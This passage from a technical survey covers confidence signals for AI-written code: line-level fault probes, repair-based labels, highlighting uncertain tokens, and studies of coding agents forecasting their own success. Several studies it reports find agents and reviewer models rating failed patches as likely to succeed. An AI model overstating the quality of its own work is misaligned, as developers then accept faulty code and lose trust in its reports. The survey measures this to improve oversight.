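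In code review this problem can reinforce itself, because the confidence score determines which code somebody checks. In the signal B example, 60 functions score 0.9 and 40 score 0.4. If the developer reviews only the 40, which contain 24 faults, and catches half of them, the records will show 12 faults among those 40 functions and none among the 60 unreviewed ones. If the team then counts every function without a recorded fault as correct, the new curve maps 0.4 to 0.70 and 0.9 to 1.0.

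If a missed fault wastes 57 minutes instead of the earlier 80, the cut-off for review is about 0.65. The developer reviewed the 40 doubtful functions before the update but reviews none after it, because every function now scores above the cut-off, even though the code is as faulty as before. With no reviews, even fewer faults reach the records, and the next update raises the scores further.

Leaving unchecked functions out of the data, instead of counting them as correct, avoids the false 1.0, but then the team has no evidence about high-confidence code. The remedy is to review some functions at random whatever their score. If a team checks a function with probability $\pi_i$, it can estimate the share of correct functions at a given score from the checked ones alone:

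$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} .$$

A reviewed function that had a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar functions that nobody reviewed. Faults that reviewers miss need a separate correction. If reviewers catch half of all faults, the true fault rate is about twice the recorded rate.

Random checks take up time that the signal was supposed to save. With 100 checks, a team can measure a success rate of 90% to within about six percentage points, before allowing for faults that the reviewers miss. At ten minutes each, the checks take almost 17 hours, mostly spent on code that is fine, and the team has to repeat them whenever the model changes.

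## Confidence in particular lines and tokens

A single confidence score for a 200-line file can help a developer decide whether to review it, but not where to start reading. Localized confidence instead gives the probability that each line or token would have to change for the code to do what the user asked. A low probability means high confidence.

Token probability also gives a number for each token. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlighted tokens with programmers, however, and proposed that the chance that a programmer will edit a token is more useful to show.

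### Using repairs as labels

To check such a signal, researchers need to know which lines were wrong, and a failed test condemns only the program as a whole. Gros and Devanbu get labels for lines and tokens by repairing the program:

1. GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, writes a function.
2. The researchers run hidden tests. If the function passes, every token counts as correct.
3. If it fails, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, try to fix it while changing as little as possible. They see the failing tests and, if there is one, a reference solution.
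4. The researchers keep the repairs that pass and choose the one that changes or inserts the fewest lines. If there is none, they compare the function with the reference solution, or discard it if there is no reference.
5. Software compares the original tokens with the repaired ones. A token counts as correct if it survives and the repair inserts nothing directly before it. A line is correct if all its tokens are.

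In one task, the function must shift the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, but return them reversed if the shift is larger than the number of digits. GPT-4o used `>=` instead of `>` for that comparison, so shifting 12 by two places returns 21 instead of 12. The repair changes one token, so the labels mark only that operator and its line as wrong.

The 1,775 tasks came from four datasets. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to the earlier Python exercises, LiveCodeBench has competition problems, and RepoCod has functions from popular GitHub projects. GPT-4o solved 46% of the tasks and Qwen 34%. The researchers obtained repairs for 61% of the failures. Nearly all the unrepaired failures were LiveCodeBench programs, which have no reference solutions. The data leaves out 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failures on LiveCodeBench. Two stronger models couldn't fix these programs, so the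 data probably overrepresents faults that are easy to repair.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on the repairs. *RepoDebug* (2025) found that models often edit code unrelated to the bug, which would mark good lines as wrong. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, made the same kind of labels for two newer models and checked 100 samples by hand. The labels matched the bug's location in nearly 90% of them.

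### Probes, samples and direct questions

Gros and Devanbu compared three methods, with token probability as a baseline.

The first uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The activations come from a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, as it reads the finished code, so the method works even when the model that wrote the code is closed. The probe reduces each token's activations to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes the maximum of each number across the line's tokens and feeds these maximums into a logistic regression. The researchers also tried activations from the 7B model.

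In the sampling method, the model writes five more answers to the same request. If a token from the original answer is kept in three of them, that token's confidence is 3/5, and a line's confidence is the average of its tokens' confidences. The last method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each line of its own code from 0 to 1.

The table gives the results for whole lines, with corrected values after Platt scaling.

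| Method | GPT-4o: raw skill | GPT-4o: corrected skill | GPT-4o: corrected ECE | Qwen: raw skill | Qwen: corrected skill | Qwen: corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences between samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Asking line by line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
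| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The probes did best, with a skill of about 0.2 on GPT-4o's lines, four times the German weather service's minimum of 0.05. They also needed little correction. The other methods were usable only after Platt scaling, and even then the line-by-line answers had an ECE of about 0.1. Individual tokens were harder to judge than lines, and the small probe's corrected skill on GPT-4o's tokens was 0.14.

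### How much of the skill comes from finding the right line

A signal can have high line-level skill without showing which lines within a program are wrong. In Klassert's data for Qwen3-Coder, 13.5% of all lines were wrong, and all of these were in failing programs, where 41.6% of lines were wrong. Suppose a signal gave every line in a failing program a 41.6% chance of being wrong and every other line a chance of zero. Its line-level skill would be 0.32 and its AUROC 0.89, even though it would score all the lines within a program the same. Some of the 0.2 skill that Gros and Devanbu found may therefore come from recognizing bad programs rather than bad lines.

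A fairer test is to rank the lines within programs already known to be wrong. Klassert did this with probes on the activations of the model that wrote the code:

| Model | Top line is faulty: probe | Top line is faulty: random order | A fault in the top three: probe | A fault in the top three: random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 38% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 19% | 71% | 38% |

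The probes find faulty lines, though less reliably than the 81% suggests. Random guesses also do well on Qwen3-Coder's failures because so many lines are wrong. The result for GPT-OSS is more impressive, since only 17% of the lines in its failing programs were wrong. When the data also included correct programs, the line probes had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, compared with about 0.9 for the best probes that judged whole programs from the same benchmark.

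The dataset a token comes from also helps predict whether it is wrong. By Gros and Devanbu's counts, about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens were wrong on HumanEval+ and about half on RepoCod. A signal based only on a token's dataset would have a token-level skill of about 0.06, which is a good part of the small probe's 0.14. When the researchers trained the probe on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its line-level skill dropped sharply. The table compares it with the other two methods on GPT-4o's code, after correction.

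| Dataset | Small probe, trained on the other datasets | Differences between samples | Asking line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| RepoCod | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Asking the model worked best on the exercises and competition problems, although the 0.36 is based on 24 faulty programs. On RepoCod, which is closest to everyday work, sampling was much better than either alternative. A team without repaired examples of its own code should probably start with sampling and train a probe once it has roughly a thousand examples.

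Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, had similar trouble with new kinds of code. They trained a ranking model on activations at the end of each line, using labeled errors in Python only, and measured what share of the faulty tokens lay in the top-ranked lines. For Code Llama's edits to existing code, the top three lines contained 64% of the faulty tokens, compared with 56% for a ranking by average token probability. For Qwen2.5-Coder's repairs of Java bugs, the trained method found only 33%, while token probability found 47%. The researchers had only 60 labeled errors from repair tasks to train on for that model. (Klassert compares the 81% above with their 64%, but the measures differ, because Klassert counts a success if any one of the three lines is faulty.)

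Other researchers have tried to locate bugs with fewer line labels or less computing time. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) trains a probe only to tell buggy programs from correct ones, then ranks lines by how heavily the probe relied on their tokens. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (Rozanov, 2026) classifies all the lines of a file while generating a single token, and reports results comparable to those of agents that reason for minutes.

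Gros and Devanbu also tested whether a probe trained only on code could detect errors in ordinary text. They used 1,200 answers from HaluBench, which contains true and invented answers to questions in several fields. The probe had an AUROC of 0.72 but was overconfident, and rescaling its scores using HaluBench answers brought its skill to only 0.07. It gave one score per answer, so the test doesn't show whether it could find the false sentence in a paragraph.

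### Marking regions by expected usefulness

A tool could also skip the probabilities and decide directly which code to highlight. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, have a model write 31 completions and show the developer the most likely one. They treat each of the 31 as code the developer might want, and mark the tokens of the displayed completion SURE or UNSURE in the way that is most useful on average across the 31.

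In the simplest version, a SURE token earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if the developer has to delete it. An UNSURE token earns only $\alpha$ because the developer spends time checking it, but loses only $\beta$ because the developer is ready for the error. If a token would have to go in a share $q$ of the samples, UNSURE is the better mark when

$$\alpha(1-q) - \beta q > (1-q) - q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha-\beta}.$$

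In the paper's worked example, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, so the threshold is 0.3. This is the same kind of rule as the earlier threshold for reviewing a function, but applied to a token.

The full system chooses all the marks together. It keeps them consistent with the program's syntax and applies a fixed penalty for each edit it starts, so the marks form sensible regions rather than scattered tokens. This also addresses a weakness of token probability. The tokens that follow from an unlikely choice can have high probability, even though they would also need to be removed if the choice was wrong.

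Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 completions in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python. They compared the marks with the changes needed to turn each suggestion into the file's real code. The UNSURE marks had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72 out of 100, while the best baseline using token probability scored 64. The system's advantage was smaller on the researchers' own measure of usefulness. It gained 84.4 points over marking everything SURE, but marking as much as possible UNSURE gained 81.8, so most of the benefit on that measure came from general caution rather than from choosing which code to mark.

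Like exact match, the comparison with the file's real code is too strict. The system also took between a second and a minute, which is too slow for completions that appear as the developer types. The marks reflect one fixed trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm from errors, whereas a calibrated probability lets each developer choose a threshold.

*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023) describes a method that removes the uncertain parts of a generated program and leaves holes in their place. The holes are chosen so that, with high probability, some way of filling them gives the correct program. The developer gets a guarantee about the code that remains, but has to write the rest.

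### Missing code

Suppose a function calculates an average by dividing a sum by the length of a list, and crashes when the list is empty. The fix adds a check above the division. No existing line has to change, so by a strict reading of the definition, every line deserves full confidence even though the function is wrong.

Such faults are common. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) found that the reference repair consisted only of inserted lines for 20.0% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 28.8% of the real Java bugs in Defects4J. Missing conditions were involved in 35% of the faults that *GLAD* (2022) examined.

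Researchers have to attach these faults to some existing line. Gros and Devanbu mark the token after the insertion, and Klassert marks the nearest line after it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) explains that researchers mark the next piece of code because it shows the developer where to make the change. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also counts the line before the gap, because code missing from the end of a file has no line after it. It calls the best treatment of omissions an open issue. Taken literally, Gros and Devanbu's rule would label every token correct in a program that lacks only its last statement.

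A developer who sees the division highlighted may read it, find nothing wrong and move on. A label such as "something may be missing before this line" would help, but the tool would have to detect that the problem is an omission. R-U-SURE can flag omissions because it can place an UNSURE mark between two tokens. The sampling method of Gros and Devanbu, as they describe it, only counts how often the samples keep each existing token. If all five samples added the check and changed nothing else, every token would still have a confidence of 100%.

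### Faults with two possible repairs

Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, give a small example of a fault with no single location. A program should add up the elements of an array from position 1 to position $N$, but its loop runs from 0 to $N-1$:

`while (i<N) {x=x+a[i]; i=i+1;}`

The developer can either make the loop run from 1 to $N$ or add `a[i+1]` instead of `a[i]`. Each repair works alone, but making both breaks the program again.

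Neither place *has* to change, so the definition applies only once a particular repair is chosen. Labels from minimal repairs are based on the smallest one, which here changes `a[i]`. They would count the loop's limits as correct, although many developers would rather fix the limits. A signal trained on such labels predicts the location of the smallest repair, which may not be where the developer makes the change.

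Shi and colleagues found that when the same model fixed the same bug more than once, its successful patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J. Some disagreement between a signal and the labels is therefore not an error. A highlight on either place in the loop would be good enough for a developer, since reading one leads to the other.

### Designs that are wrong throughout

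If a program uses the wrong algorithm, the smallest repair may replace most of it. The labels then depend on coincidences, such as which variable names and closing brackets the two versions share. Repairs to GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench programs changed 46% of the tokens on average. Across all datasets, the average was 65% when Gros and Devanbu had to fall back on a reference solution.

Small faults were also uncommon in Klassert's data. Only about a fifth of the Qwen3-Coder programs that failed their LiveCodeBench tests had a repair that affected three lines or fewer. For about half of the failed programs, the repair model found no fix in four attempts. Faults in established projects seem to be more compact. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) describes a study of 374 faults in three real systems, in which 30% were confined to a single line and around 10% spread over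 more than 25 lines.

Models also have more trouble locating faults that span several lines. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models could often identify some of the faulty lines but rarely all. On Defects4J files with three or more faulty lines, at least one of ten attempts identified every faulty line in fewer than 10% of cases.

Highlighting individual lines could mislead a developer whose program needs a different algorithm, because they might just patch the most strongly highlighted lines. When most lines have low confidence, a tool should probably drop the highlights and advise the developer to reconsider the whole function.

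### From lines to the whole program

A function is correct only if none of its lines needs to change, so it is tempting to multiply the lines' probabilities of being correct. If line $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of being wrong, this gives

$$P(\text{function correct}) = \prod_i (1-q_i),$$

which holds only if the faults are independent. Without that assumption, the line probabilities fix only a range:

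$$1 - \sum_i q_i \;\le\; P(\text{function correct}) \;\le\; 1 - \max_i q_i .$$

If 20 lines each have a 3% chance of being wrong, multiplying their chances of being right gives a probability of 0.54 that all 20 are right. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.40, if no two lines are ever wrong together, to 0.97, if the lines are always wrong together.

Real faults are far from independent, since one misunderstanding of the task can make ten lines wrong. Klassert's Qwen3-Coder programs averaged 18.5 lines, and 13.5% of all lines were wrong. If faults were independent at that rate, only about 7% of 18-line programs would be entirely correct. But about three quarters of the programs were entirely correct, because the wrong lines were concentrated in the rest.

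The product can also be too high. Suppose the array program is certainly wrong, and developers are equally likely to repair either the loop's limits or the expression inside it. Each place then has a 50% chance of needing no change. Multiplying these chances gives a 25% chance that the program is correct, but the true chance is zero.

Estimating the probability for the whole program separately is safer. Gros and Devanbu trained their probe jointly on tokens, lines and whole programs, so it can score any of them directly. Klassert trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each answer and tested it on Campos and colleagues' LiveCodeBench data for Qwen3-Coder. The probe's skill at predicting whole-program correctness was 0.59, compared with 0.47 for Campos and colleagues' best correction of token probabilities.

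The two levels then fit together without any assumption of independence. A line can be wrong only if the program is wrong, so

$$P(\text{line wrong}) = P(\text{program wrong}) \times P(\text{line wrong} \mid \text{program wrong}).$$

If a function has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a particular line is at fault in 40% of the cases where the function is wrong, that line has a 12% chance of being wrong. The developer needs the 30% to decide whether to review the function, and the 40% to decide which line to read first.

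## Coding agents' estimates of their own success

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug. A forecast of its success covers the whole attempt, and success usually means that the final patch passes tests the agent never saw.

One way to get such a forecast is to combine the agent's confidence in its individual steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last step's confidence, the average across steps, and the lowest value. For three steps with confidences of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, these methods give 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40. The lowest value makes sense if one bad step ruins the attempt, but coding agents recover from many bad steps. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) describes an agent that solved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified even though 21% of its tool calls (the commands and edits it issued) ended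 in an error.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps goes wrong for the same reason as multiplying the probabilities of lines, because failures cluster. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, where each request builds on the code that the last one left. The agents completed 74% of the requests in these chains on average. If failures were independent, only about one attempt in 400 would get through all 20 without a fault, but 39% did. The correct product uses the chance that each step succeeds when everything before it is right:

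$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{step } k \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, k-1 \text{ right}).$$

Agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. If each request succeeded independently at that rate, agents would complete all 20 in a series $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time, which is close to the 39%. Success on late steps is also weak evidence about the whole attempt. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the share of attempts with no failure so far fell from 34.9% early in a task to 9.0% at the end, while the share of steps passed fell only from 40.7% to 27.8%.

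The other change is that the forecaster learns more as the work goes on. If $I_t$ is the information available at stage $t$, a perfect forecast is $p_t = P(Y = 1 \mid I_t)$, and its average over many tasks is the same at every stage:

$$E[p_t] = P(Y = 1).$$

As agents work, their forecasts should rise on tasks that are going well and fall on the others, so discrimination should improve, or at least not get worse. But the average forecast across all tasks should stay at the success rate. If it drifts, the forecasts are miscalibrated at some stage.

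### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts at all three stages. They picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average task involves changing 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

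The forecaster was a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. Before the work, it could read the task and search the repository, but it could not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. Afterward, it read the finished patch and the changed code. In another version of the last stage, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability of success.

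The table shows the results, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper gives them. The skill scores are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and success rates.

| Model (actual success) | Stage | Average forecast | AUROC | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 | −0.76 |
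| GPT-5.2-Codex | After, bugs first | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | −3.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | −2.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After, bugs first | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 | −1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 | −0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 | −0.83 |
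| Claude Opus 4.5 | After, bugs first | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 | −0.32 |

Every forecast was far too high, and every skill score was negative, so a developer would have done better to assume the model's average success rate for every task. In the standard review after the work, 72% of the failed patches received a probability of at least 0.7, so a developer who accepted those patches without checking them would have let most of the failures through.

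Agreement between the three models did not make their estimates reliable. Before starting work, all three gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs before estimating, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

The AUROC values are much less certain than the overconfidence. With 100 tasks and only 22 to 35 successes per model, most of the intervals include 0.5. Forecasts made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the standard review did for all three models, even though the reviewer had more information. None of these differences is significant on its own, so the pattern is weak evidence at most. The researchers suspect that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's estimate. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The first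 forecast was 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting inside Chromium. After the reviewer saw a patch whose logic "seems sound", its estimate was 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. At the three checkpoints, the average forecast was 67%, 63% and 47% for GPT, 87%, 80% and 67% for Gemini, and 58%, 37% and 17% for Claude. This drift alone shows that the forecasts were miscalibrated. The decline also did little to identify failing attempts, because the average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within about five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell further in successful attempts (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though with 22 successes that could be chance.

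Expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading here. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, but only because its average forecast was falling past the true success rate of 27%. By the last checkpoint, Claude was underconfident. A team that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs alike. It would also have had trouble placing the checkpoints, because nobody knows during a run when 75% of the steps are done.

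### Looking for bugs first

A reviewer that looks for bugs can catch an error that a standard reviewer misses, as happened with a patch for OpenLibrary, an open-source library catalog. The task was to make a new kind of identifier appear in search results, and the agent's patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program requests from its search engine. The standard reviewer noted that this matched how the program handles other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs found that a separate function, `get_doc`, builds the output and would leave out the new field even if the search engine returned it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

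One example can't show whether the instruction helps in general. Telling a reviewer to find bugs might lower its confidence in every patch, and when only 22% to 35% of patches are right, any general drop in confidence improves calibration. To separate this effect from a better ability to tell correct patches from incorrect ones, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on patches that passed and on patches that failed. If the average drop is $d_{\text{pass}}$ for passing patches and $d_{\text{fail}}$ for failing ones, the gap between the two groups' average forecasts grows by $d_{\text{fail}} - d_{\text{pass}}$, so an equal drop leaves the gap unchanged.

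Searching for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it did not help GPT tell them apart. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. These two models seem to have found real evidence of bugs, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. But the difference between the drops on good and bad patches is not significant for either model (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini) and might not hold in a larger sample.

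This explains why recalibration worked at least as well for GPT. Platt scaling can lower all the forecasts without a second review, and it brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts must mostly lie close to 35%, so they are little more useful than the constant signal A. For Claude, recalibration could correct the average forecast, but it couldn't find the kind of missing connection that the reviewer found in OpenLibrary. A team using such a model could search for bugs and then recalibrate, because Claude's forecasts were still 20 points too high after the search. The search took about twice as many steps as the standard review and cost \$0.52 per patch instead of \$0.23.

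Favoritism toward their own work can't be the main cause of the models' overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and both were overconfident about either model's work.

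### Ten older models on SWE-bench Verified

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran a larger test with older models. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its probability of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its answer.

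All ten models were overconfident here too, but confidence moved in the opposite direction to what Kaddour and colleagues found. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The difference may come from the set-up. Barkan and colleagues asked the model about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to review a run and consider "signs of confusion". The models and tasks also differed. A change in confidence during a run seems to depend on who is asked and how the question is worded, which makes it a poor warning of failure.

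Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, got better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail as they worked, with a significantly higher AUROC for their final estimates than for their first. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it kept rising slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until the estimates for the two groups overlapped again. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

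Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts lead to good decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for short Python tasks, chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Each contract paid \$1 for a success and charged \$1 for a failure. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and a model should accept only when its chance of success is above 0.5. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Signal C had the same problem.

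Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 failed just as often and barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero.

### Later models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses newer models to repeat the test of forecasts made before work begins. On 189 command-line tasks, forecasts from the large open model GLM-5.2 were 13 to 15 percentage points too high, while those from two models of 9 billion parameters were 22 to 41 points too high.

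GLM-5.2 has an advantage partly because it solved 73% of the easier set of tasks at the first attempt, so its average forecast couldn't have been more than 27 points too high. Its Brier score on that set was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 that a constant forecast of 73% would get. A stated probability can mean little unless the reader knows which model it comes from. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

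Cuadron and Gupta tested even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but asked them for a verdict on whether code was correct instead of a probability. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

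A yes-or-no verdict is a confidence signal with two values, and its AUROC is the average of the share of correct code accepted and the share of wrong code rejected. With equal numbers of each, that average equals the share of right verdicts, so 53% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.53. The best of the ten models reached at most about 0.58. These values are close to the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for standard reviews by much weaker models. The newer test is harder in one respect, because both versions answer the same request and the reviewer can't score better by noticing that a task is difficult. Probabilities might also have revealed differences that yes-or-no verdicts hide. Still, these results give no sign that reviewing has improved as fast as coding.

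A team can also estimate an agent's chance of success without asking the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates an ability for each combination of model and agent software and a difficulty for each task, using features such as the task's text. A logistic curve then turns ability and difficulty into a probability of success. Exam boards model candidates and questions the same way. The forecasts don't use the agent's opinion, so its overconfidence can't bias them.

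### Scoring the agent's text with a second model

Providers of commercial agents often withhold token probabilities, but they can't hide the text that the agent writes. Grotov and Malykh have a small open model, Qwen3-4B, read that text and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same thing. At each position $t$, the small model has a probability $q$ for every possible next token. If the agent wrote $y_t$ and the small model's own first choice was $\hat{y}_t$, two of the measurements are

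$$s_t = -\ln q(y_t), \qquad g_t = \ln q(\hat{y}_t) - \ln q(y_t).$$

The first measurement is the surprise of the agent's token, which is the negative natural log of the probability the small model gives it. The second is the gap between that token's log probability and that of the small model's most likely token. If the agent's token has a probability of 0.05 and the most likely token has 0.60, the surprise is 3.0 and the gap is 2.5. The third is the entropy of the small model's probabilities, as in the earlier score for single programs. One pass over the text gives all three and takes about a tenth of a second per step.

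The method turns these measurements into a score as follows:

1. Take the agent's three most recent steps and separate its reasoning from its actions, meaning the tool calls themselves.
2. For each of the three measurements in each part, calculate eight summaries: the mean, variance, highest and lowest values, skewness, trend, and the averages over the first and last tenth of the tokens. This gives 48 features.
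3. Add the lengths of the two parts, for 50 features in total.
4. Feed the features into a logistic regression fitted on past tool calls, with a penalty that drops features of little use.

Measuring uncertainty separately for reasoning and actions matters because averaging over both partly cancels the signal of failure. Before a failing tool call, the small model was more uncertain than usual about the reasoning but less uncertain about the action.

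The researchers trained the method on 10,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B at tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real GitHub issues. They also trained the small model to imitate the agent's writing. The table shows how well different scores predicted failed tool calls on SWE-bench Verified.

| Score | What it needs from the agent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | An answer to a question | 0.57 |
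| Average token probability, last step | Token probabilities | 0.68 |
| 48 features of the agent's own token probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.82 |
| Small model, untrained | Text | 0.61 |
| Small model, trained, reasoning and actions pooled | Text | 0.71 |
| Small model, trained, reasoning and actions separate | Text | 0.76–0.77 |

On held-out SWE-rebench tasks, the trained score had a skill of 0.215, compared with 0.019 for the untrained small model. A small model trained on Qwen's attempts also worked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose token probabilities are hidden, but less well than one trained on Claude's own text (AUROC 0.69 versus 0.76).

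These figures look much better than any agent's forecast in the earlier studies, but the score predicts a much easier event, which is that the next tool call will run without an error. It doesn't directly measure whether the agent will solve the task. The incomplete OpenLibrary patch, for example, might well have run without an error. Some errors are also useful. When an agent writes a test to reproduce a bug, the test is supposed to fail, but any call that ends with an error code counts as a failure.

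In the paper's own experiment, reducing tool-call errors did not increase task success. The experiment added a gate that blocks a tool call when the score is too low and asks the agent to plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tool calls that ended in an error fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. On DA-Code, a set of data analysis tasks, errors fell from 14% to 6% and task success from 64% to 63%.

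The gate caught 72% of the failing calls on SWE-bench Verified. If its "false-veto rate" of 14% is the share of sound calls it blocked, about four in ten blocked calls would have run without trouble. Each block made the agent plan something else. The researchers ran each condition once, on 500 attempts, so the five-point drop could be chance. Even so, the results don't suggest that fewer errors led to more solved tasks. The gate might help a team save computing costs, but it doesn't show which patches to trust.

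### Using the whole record of an attempt

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), estimates the probability that an agent succeeded at the whole task. It uses the 48 features of the agent's own token probabilities, which describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how steady they are within each step, how confident the model was in its first and last steps, and how long the attempt was. A logistic regression turns these features into the estimate.

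The researchers tested it on factual questions, reasoning problems and GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require tools. AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.82 on the seven benchmarks with published figures, none of which involves repairing a software project. Curves fitted to one set of tasks sometimes failed badly on another. On a set of very hard exam questions, ECE was 0.50 with a curve from a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.03 with a curve fitted to those questions. AUROC was about 0.64 in both cases, so the curve from the multiple-choice test preserved the ranking but got the overall level of confidence wrong, as would happen if the base rate changed.

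*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) is the closest test for coding. Three small open models solved short tasks in Python, SQL and Bash, in at most ten turns. Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses token-probability features, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.80. A probe that predicts success from the average of the model's activations at the end of each action had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and did better than Zhang and colleagues' method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The Brier scores and success rates imply a Brier skill score of −0.05 to 0.25 for Zhang and colleagues' method and 0.04 to 0.31 for the probe.

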